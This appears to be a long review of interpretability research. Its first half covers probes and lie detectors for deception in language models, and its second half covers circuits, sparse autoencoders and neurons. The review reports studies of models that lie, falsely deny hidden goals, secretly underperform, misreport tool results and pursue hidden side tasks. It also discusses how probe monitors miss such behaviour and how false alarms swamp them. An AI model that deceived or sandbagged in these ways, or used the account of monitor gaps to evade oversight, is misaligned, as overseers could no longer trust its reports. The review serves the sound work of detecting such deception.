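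Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes for the middle column. They define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, which also involves the last column. The last row occurs in practice. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

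### Early truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 simple true and false statements on six topics. For most topics, they started from a table of facts and made false statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", by taking a value from another row. They recorded the activations of two language models reading these statements, trained an MLP probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probe's average accuracy was 71% for OPT 6.7B and 83% for the other model. Showing OPT 6.7B a few labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true gave an accuracy of only 54%.

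Azaria and Mitchell expected to find such information because it helps a model predict text. For instance, a correction is more likely to follow a false statement such as "The sun orbits the Earth". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated one way a model could learn this information, by training a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The transformer first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions.

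*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the probing experiment on LLaMA 30B, then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

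A probe that tracked truth should get about 80% on the negated facts. One that was completely unaffected by "not" would get a little under 20%, because it would be wrong wherever it was previously right. The actual results fall between these two figures and are worse than guessing. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, which helped only a little.

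More varied training data would probably produce better probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann think one problem would remain. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of these are also widely believed and easy to check. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on them as one that detects "true". Distinguishing the two would require statements that are true but not commonly believed, which researchers often can't label with confidence.

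Even a perfectly accurate truth probe might not show what the model treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them. Similarly, a probe trained on correct labels could learn to reverse a model's systematic errors.

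Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, were more optimistic. Using visualisations, probes and interventions, they concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly. They also found that the difference of means, which they call mass-mean probing, identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. The interventions put their result on the "causally effective" rung for such statements.

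### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so they searched for a direction that respects this rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻).
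2. Record the activations at the last token, and subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and the average of all the "No" versions from each "No" version. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
3. Fit a linear probe *p* that minimises the average of the following loss over all questions:

*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

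The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe by whichever reading was more accurate. The accuracy on a test set therefore can't fall below 50%.

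Across five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This misled one model, UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. It didn't mislead most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS can recover the right answer when a model's output is wrong comes mainly from one model.

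But arbitrary features also satisfy the loss, as Farquhar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For example, a probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. The probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version if the property holds, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe detects only that property.

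Farquhar and colleagues found that, in practice, these methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages is supposed to remove the most prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on LLaMA 30B with plain statements and their negations, and reached very low losses but accuracies of only 50% to 57%. At one layer of the model, the probe gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect negation. The probes they report in detail had a hidden layer, which could exploit differences that remain after subtracting the averages.

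### From false statements to deceptive answers

Later researchers have tried to detect deception in a model's own responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic probe on Llama 3.3 70B. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduces the probe, describes it as reading layer 22 and learning from true statements paired with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. Because the statements are true in both classes, the probe has to tell the classes apart by detecting the instruction or something that follows from it, rather than falsehood.

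Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its tokens' scores, so the threshold should be the score that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of all tokens in the ordinary responses exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

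Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) introduced Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models tell because of a prompt or fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of this kind had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When models were prompted to lie, the detectors generally worked better on the more capable ones. The researchers then fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One of them assumes the user is a woman when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

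| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies learned in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The first probe's AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still gave lies higher scores than honest answers about three times out of four, but the threshold, set on ordinary responses, was in the wrong place. Fine-tuning alone did not cause its failure, because it also scored 0.5 when a prompt produced the same behaviour about gender. Fine-tuning probably did cause the second probe's decline, because that probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version.

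One response is to use a different probe for each kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the design of the training prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and that probes matched to a type of deception beat a universal one. But choosing the right probe requires knowing in advance what kind of deception to expect. Cooney and colleagues trained a single general probe on the more varied data from this work, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe.

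### Can the labels be trusted?

A failed test is evidence against a probe only if the labels are right. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses Liars' Bench data, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. This rule assumes that the model still treats the correct answer as true when told to deceive, and isn't just playing a role.

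Smith and colleagues argue that neither assumption is safe. In one test scenario, a secret agent has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about the agent's posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked who had probably written prompts of this sort, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It almost always dropped the role when told to stop role-playing. But when the researchers used a prompt saying that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think that this prompt changed what the model treats as true, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest answer.

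Even a deliberately wrong answer is not always clearly deceptive. An early version of one Liars' Bench task asked questions about hazardous biology and warned that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so to obstruct the user. The rule labels this as deception, although a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to say so. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for this task, and it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers.

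Smith and colleagues also want to separate strategic deception from conditioned responses. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be reacting to the name without computing anything about what Alice will believe. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with its likely effect on the other person. A written chain of thought can sometimes show whether the deception is strategic, but a test set that relies on it only includes deception the model has put into words. Cooney and colleagues used this kind of evidence to verify their fine-tuned models and acknowledge that it favoured the chain-of-thought detector, which scored 0.82.

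Role-play also affects what a probe should detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character, so the probe could not rely on differences between prompts.

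*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a clear example of confounded labels. Probes trained only on contexts where the model complied and answered truthfully had an AUC near zero on deceptive answers. They ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, so the information about truth must have been there. In the training contexts, the truth always matched the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could learn either, but under deception the two are opposites. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer.

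### Probes on large current models

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these problems by training probes on falsehoods that a reader can verify from the transcript, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it has just used. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts. In many of them, an honest or dishonest answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed merely by detecting that the first answer was dishonest.

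The researchers tested these probes on open-weight models, some with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, that worked as agents on long computer tasks while pursuing a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On one benchmark, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, and the best language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning had 97.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The prompts told these agents to pursue the side task, so the result doesn't show how well probes detect deception that arises in other ways.

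A harder test used pairs of fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though one of them has it. A reader can't tell from the text which denial is false. For five of eight hidden goals, the probes had an AUC between 90.4% and 99.7%. But a simpler method that needs only the model's output probabilities did about equally well. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. Its median AUC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

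Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, but only 2%, which is chance level, when it said that the user was on the free tier. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. This may be correct, but it makes the probe hard to evaluate, because the same reasoning could be used to explain away any miss. They had independent evidence in another case, where a probe performed poorly (an AUC of 63%) on a model that secretly underperforms in mathematics, but improved to 93% once the context included an example of the behaviour. Whether or not the persona explanation is correct, an auditor who gets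 a negative result in one context can't assume that it holds in others.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A probe can have a high AUC and still miss many cases at the thresholds people would use in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe therefore had access only to what GLM-4.7-Flash computed from the text, not to the agents' internal states. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly warns that even an AUC of 0.998 doesn't prove that a monitor has identified malicious content.

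False alarms matter most when deception is rare. If a share *π* of responses is deceptive, and a probe catches a share *r* of these and falsely flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

*πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Suppose a model writes a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A false-alarm rate of 1% gives 9,999 false alarms, whatever the detection rate. The table applies three of the detection rates above, assuming that they carry over:

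| Detection rate | Deceptive responses caught | Missed | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 96 | 4 | 0.95% |
| 73.2% | 73 | 27 | 0.73% |
| 18.9% | 19 | 81 | 0.19% |

Even with the best probe, a reviewer would have to read about 105 flagged responses to find one that is deceptive. In a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, the probe with a 73.2% detection rate would look excellent, because 98.7% of its alarms would be real. If one response in 100 were deceptive, only 43% of its alarms would be real.

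In the original example, that probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.007%, with no loss of detection, for half of its alarms to be real. A rate that low is hard to measure. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* set its threshold with 1,000 ordinary responses, so only ten lie above the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. A threshold set on one kind of text may also produce far more false alarms on another.

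### Probes in deployed monitoring

Developers already use probes to monitor live systems, but the documented cases mostly concern misuse by users rather than deception by models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitoring Google now uses in Gemini. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In the paper's tests, the best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model that reads each prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the computing cost.

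Labels are less of a problem here because the request is in the text, where people can check it. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages over tokens, one suspicious token with a score of 10 among 999 tokens with a score of 0 gives an average of 0.01. MultiMax, one of the new designs by Kramár and colleagues, instead takes the highest score in the prompt for each of several learned directions and adds these scores. Better designs helped with length, but probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, and attacks that adapt to the defences remained a problem.

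Small numerical differences between machines seem to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that those reading a fixed prompt still worked when the batch size or numerical precision changed.

Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends prompts whose scores fall between two thresholds to the language model. When the probe sent on about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone.

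A second check can also reduce the false alarms in the base-rate example. If a reviewer confirmed 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 66 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 40% would be real. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using probes to monitor risky deployments but warn that false positives may be a challenge. A reviewer who sees only the text can't confirm some kinds of deception, such as a false denial of a hidden goal that has the same wording as an honest one.

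## Building explanations up from neurons, features and circuits

A researcher can use a probe to detect a false denial without learning how the model produced it. Bottom-up research tries to explain how models produce their outputs by working out what the parts of a network do and how they combine.

### The procedure

Most bottom-up studies look for a circuit, the connected components behind one behaviour, in four steps:

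1. Choose the units. Common choices are attention heads, neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder.
2. Work out what each unit responds to and what it writes into the residual stream.
3. Trace the connections, usually backwards from the output. Find the units that change the logits directly, then the units that feed into those, and so on.
4. Test the account by changing or removing units and measuring the effect on the output.

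For an attention head, step 2 has two parts. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position so far, and it attends most to positions whose keys have a large dot product with the query. It then copies information from those positions as value vectors. In the running example, a useful head would attend from "cabinet" to "keys" and copy the fact that "keys" is plural. A neuron's output is simpler because the neuron always adds its activation times one fixed vector.

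Step 3 relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before the last matrix, the model divides the stream by its overall size *r*. A component with output *c* therefore makes a direct contribution to the logit difference of

(1/*r*) × (*u*(are) − *u*(is)) · *c*

where *u*(are) and *u*(is) are the rows of the last matrix for the two words. Researchers can compute this direct effect for every component from a single run. The total effect also includes whatever the component changes in later ones. A head that moves the number of "keys" early in the network might have no direct effect and still be essential.

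### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a whole circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

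A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The "S" in one of the class names stands for the subject, here "John".

| Class of head | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | Copies information about "John" to "went" |
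| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal, using the copy at "went" |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
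| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the classes in roughly the reverse order, using a technique they call path patching. It replaces a head's output with the same head's output on another prompt, but only along chosen routes, such as the route to the logits or to the queries of a later head. The other prompt had the same structure but three unrelated names, so nothing in it identified the right answer.

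Wang and colleagues first found the three name movers by patching the route to the logits. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Patching the routes into those heads revealed the duplicate token and induction heads.

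The heads at the second "John" mainly pass on the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues altered this position information, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Nobody could have learned from the model's answers alone that it uses position in this way.

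Surprisingly, removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads started to copy "Mary" instead. Wang and colleagues suspect that these backup heads are a side effect of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Someone who tested only whether the name movers were necessary would have wrongly concluded that the model hardly uses them.

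### How well the circuit holds up

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran it alone, replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names. They preferred averages to zeros because later parts of the network may depend on a head's usual output. With only the circuit running, the average logit difference was 0.46 below the whole model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

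That score alone can't show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and either is enough for the right answer. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect score. But if we remove that circuit, the researcher's account predicts failure while the model carries on with the other. Wang and colleagues therefore require that

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

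is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. They call this completeness. There are far too many sets to try, so they sampled them in three ways. With random sets and with whole classes of heads, the differences were small. But when they built *K* one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

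They also checked that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With that set removed, removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, reproduced the model's logit difference about as well as the full one. Removing random sets of components showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so a circuit can do as well as another on logit difference and still be less complete. Both circuits failed the hardest test, a search for the sets whose removal gave the worst results, by similar margins.

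The circuit did help predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect (0.4%). They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

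The account also omits the feed-forward blocks. Removing any single block after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The study therefore only partly reaches the top rung of the ladder. It describes how attention heads route the names in sentences from 15 templates, in a model with about 117 million parameters.

### The same methods on a model 600 times larger

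Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied these methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it gets from the text of the right answer to a multiple-choice question to that answer's letter, but not how it determines which answer is right.

Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 feed-forward blocks supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When they transferred the activations of these 45 components from one question to another, most of the model's performance on the new answer transferred too. Some heads, which they call content gatherers, bring information from the text of the correct answer to the last position. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the matching letter (A, B, C or D)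 and copy it to the output.

Describing what the correct letter heads respond to was harder. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the queries and keys represent "Nth item in a list". On ordinary questions, they could reduce the varying part of both to three dimensions without loss. If those dimensions stood for a place in a list, they should also work with other labels:

| Change to the questions | Result with the three dimensions |
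|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introduction | No significant difference |
| Random capitals, such as O, E, B, P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Little contribution from these heads, and the model itself did badly |

The heads seem to combine a general signal for list position with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues described what the heads do in seven lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names are only approximately correct. Someone who tested the pseudocode only on ordinary questions would have thought it was exact.

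Patching also gave Lieberum and colleagues a result they couldn't satisfactorily explain. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Later components may compensate for a change, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. A patch can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, which was the issue in the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues.

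### Why neurons seemed unreadable

An attention head or a feed-forward block can carry many kinds of information, so researchers want smaller units to interpret. Neurons are the obvious candidates. Researchers usually interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron can share a convincing theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase.

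To measure how common this is, the researchers had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the theme changes with the dataset. The researchers also counted how often a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs,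 compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets.

The study shows that a theme found in one dataset is weak evidence about what any unit represents. It doesn't prove that feed-forward neurons can't be interpreted, because the "neurons" it examined were coordinates of BERT's output vector rather than activations inside a feed-forward block.

Feed-forward neurons had a similar reputation, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity, and the favoured explanation for it was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features, 120° apart:

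A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither neuron has a single meaning. Later layers can still recover a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and treating negative results as zero. If only A is active, the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A and B each appear at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

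Finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to establish superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, a neuron can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. A layer with two neurons might store just two features, as (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, but each neuron responds to both because the directions don't line up with the neurons.

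### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns these overlapping directions from a large collection of activations. For each activation *h*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The list *f* has many more entries than *h*, and each entry is the strength of one feature. The columns of *W*_d are the features' directions, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction of *h*. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

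*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features. The columns of *W*_d have to keep a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking *f* and lengthening the columns.

In the example with three features, the activation (1, 0) can be reconstructed exactly as 1 × A or as 1.5 × A + 0.5 × B + 0.5 × C. The penalty is *λ* for the first and 2.5*λ* for the second, so minimizing the loss selects the single feature. But the penalty also means that the autoencoder gets a lower loss by slightly underestimating A's strength, even when it has learned exactly the right directions. If *λ* is 0.2, an exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.2, while reducing A's strength to 0.9 gives 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19.

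In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time, and published the results on its Transformer Circuits Thread.

Reconstruction errors are a serious problem in large models. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the residual stream at one layer with a leading sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. These figures are extrapolations, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that converting the damage into an amount of training computation is hard to get right. But the damage may be worse for a circuit of features, which needs autoencoders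 at several layers. A researcher could end up explaining a much weaker model than the one they meant to study.

The practical results were also disappointing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on probes that detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes restricted to sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes on kinds of requests missing from the training data. This result agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues found on their 113 properties.

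### Following a prompt through the features

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, use features to trace how a model handles one prompt. They replace the feed-forward blocks with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activation. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends.
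2. Run the version with the transcoder, keeping those attention patterns fixed and adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. With the attention patterns fixed, this is the first feature's activation times a constant weight.
4. Remove the weak connections, and group similar features by hand.
5. Suppress or replace features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

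For example, if a feature for Texas has an activation of 3 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to that feature's input. In one demonstration, Anthropic had the model name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step.

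The researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without the corrections in step 2, the transcoder version chose the same next word as the original model in only about half of cases. The corrections make the output match, but they have no interpretation, so a graph that depends heavily on them explains little.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes them, which is an important part of the computation. As with early versions of LRP, a graph could show that information from "keys" reached "cabinet", but not why a head attended to "keys". This matters in the indirect object circuit, where half of the heads direct the name movers' attention to "Mary". Attribution graphs were part of an effort to decompose models completely. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*,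 that effort is no longer the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team.

### Explanations that fit too easily

A bottom-up study usually searches through very many components, and some will look meaningful by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional situations, because it didn't correct for testing so many regions at once.

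A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is the language-model equivalent of the dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues point out that saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of such networks. For sparse autoencoders, this may be because the text already contains readable structure, which a random network largely preserves. A feature for French text may then show only that some of the input was French. Features of a trained model can still reflect something it learned, but a high average readability score doesn't show which ones do.

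Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For example, a researcher who finds neurons that seem to track plural subjects could run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and report how much better the trained one did.

Even in a trained network, a search may return one of several circuits that fit the behavior, as in the tiny networks of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In a language model, the result also depends on the researchers' choices, including which prompts to use, which values replace the removed components, and how much performance loss to accept. Two teams could therefore find different circuits for "are" and both be right that their components are sufficient.

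### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues had already found that feed-forward neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. An important advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model, so no second network has to approximate them and there is no reconstruction error.

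In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

where *g* and *u* are learned vectors and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can have different meanings. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, therefore treats them separately, as the neuron's two poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues had given the median neuron of their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

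Newer models, better tools and a more generous standard may each account for part of this change. Cammarata counts related offshoots as part of a neuron's main function. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call these unrelated. Another neuron responded to the Titanic and to seemingly unrelated passages. Many of these passages came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

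Cammarata also disputes the evidence that first made superposition popular. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find this circuit in 2019, now says that no later neuron reads the combination. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret at the time, but 99% to 100% are when the architecture is improved and the size and training data stay the same. This weakens the case for superposition in InceptionV1, though it can't settle whether language models use superposition.

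Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used stricter tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They group a neuron's strong activations by the components that cause them and the components that use the result, so two dissimilar texts can belong together if the neuron does the same work in both. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether it was enough to predict the neuron's behaviour:

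- A language model that had only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

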